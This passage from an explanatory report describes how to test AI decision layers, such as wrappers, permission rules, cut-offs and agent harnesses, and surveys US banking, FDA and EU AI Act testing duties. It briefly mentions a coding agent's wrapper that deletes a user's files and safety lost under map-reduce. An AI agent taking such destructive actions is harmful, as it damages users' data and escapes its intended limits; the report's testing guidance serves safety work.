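Separate tests are useful because a whole-system test measures the risk but may not identify its cause. For example, Gringras's whole-system comparison measured the loss of safety under map-reduce, but discovering the missing answer options required inspecting each call's input. Lee and colleagues insist on testing complete agents, but they also recommend using the model alone as a reference, because otherwise developers cannot easily tell whether a weakness was already in the model or appeared with the harness. To find the cause, Lee and colleagues call for ablations.

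The two kinds of test are therefore compatible, but some results apply more widely than others. If a wrapper mishandles quotation marks, it will mishandle them for any model that sends the same command, so a scripted test is enough to find the fault. The effect of an instruction or a summary depends on how the model responds to it, so a result with one model may not hold for another. It makes sense to call a layer "safe" by itself if it is a rule that blocks a command every time, but not if it is a sentence in a prompt.

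### A minimal programme

A company could cover the main risks with five steps:

1. Record the exact configuration, list the harms that matter and set the acceptable limits before testing.
2. Feed the layer scripted outputs, both correct and dangerous, and check every resulting action.
3. Run the complete system several times on realistic cases, alongside the previous version and, where possible, the model alone. For an agent, include sessions long enough to trigger context compaction.
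4. If harm increases, inspect what each part received and remove or restore parts to find the cause.
5. Run the new version silently where possible, then introduce it gradually. For each case, record the model's output, the version of the rule, the action and its result, as well as the probability of the action if chance played a part.

A bank that changes a cut-off can usually do less testing than a company that gives an agent access to customer databases. But even the bank needs the records described in the fifth step, which resemble those that Earnest now has to keep.

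Lee and colleagues recommend a new safety test whenever a system's model, instructions, tools or way of coordinating calls changes. Thresholds also need retesting, because they can become wrong even when the software stays the same.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A cut-off | Recent scores under the new rule, with errors counted separately for each group |
| A wrapper, permission rule or access right | All scripted outputs, then a sample of complete runs |
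| Instructions, tools or summaries that the model reads | The complete system, including long sessions |
| The model or its version | The complete system, and the calibration of any scores |
| The costs, the customers or the patients | Calibration and the cut-off, even if the software is the same |

A serious incident should also trigger a retest, with the incident added to the scripted cases. Companies that use a model over the internet need to know when the supplier changes it. Otherwise, they may rely on test results for a configuration that no longer exists.

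### Who has to test

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011 as the main US guidance for banks. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A credit score would normally fit this definition, but fixed rules with no such theory behind them don't, so an eligibility rule like Earnest's probably wouldn't either.

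The guidance covers how banks use a model's output, and warns that even an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, though an urgent business need can justify an exception with extra controls. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

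The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, although banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for them. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

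For clinical alerts, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the US Food and Drug Administration interprets the law. Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
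- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the user probably won't have time for such a review. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as an example of what remains a device. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would probably be one too. For exempt software, the FDA recommends describing how the developer validated the algorithm, and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review its recommendations in practice. This would test the decision layer, since it examines what a person does with the output. The guidance is not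 binding, although the underlying law is.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models and systems. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, and to reduce that risk. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

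The duty for systems comes closer to requiring a test of the decision layer. The European Commission's *Article 9* says providers must test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market or into service, using measures and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Providers may also test in real-world conditions. A hospital or bank that later changes a cut-off could still be using a configuration that the provider never tested.

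This duty does not apply yet, because an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). These include systems for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). An ordinary coding agent would usually fall into neither category, so even after these dates its developer may have no duty under Article 9 to test the wrapper that deletes a user's files.
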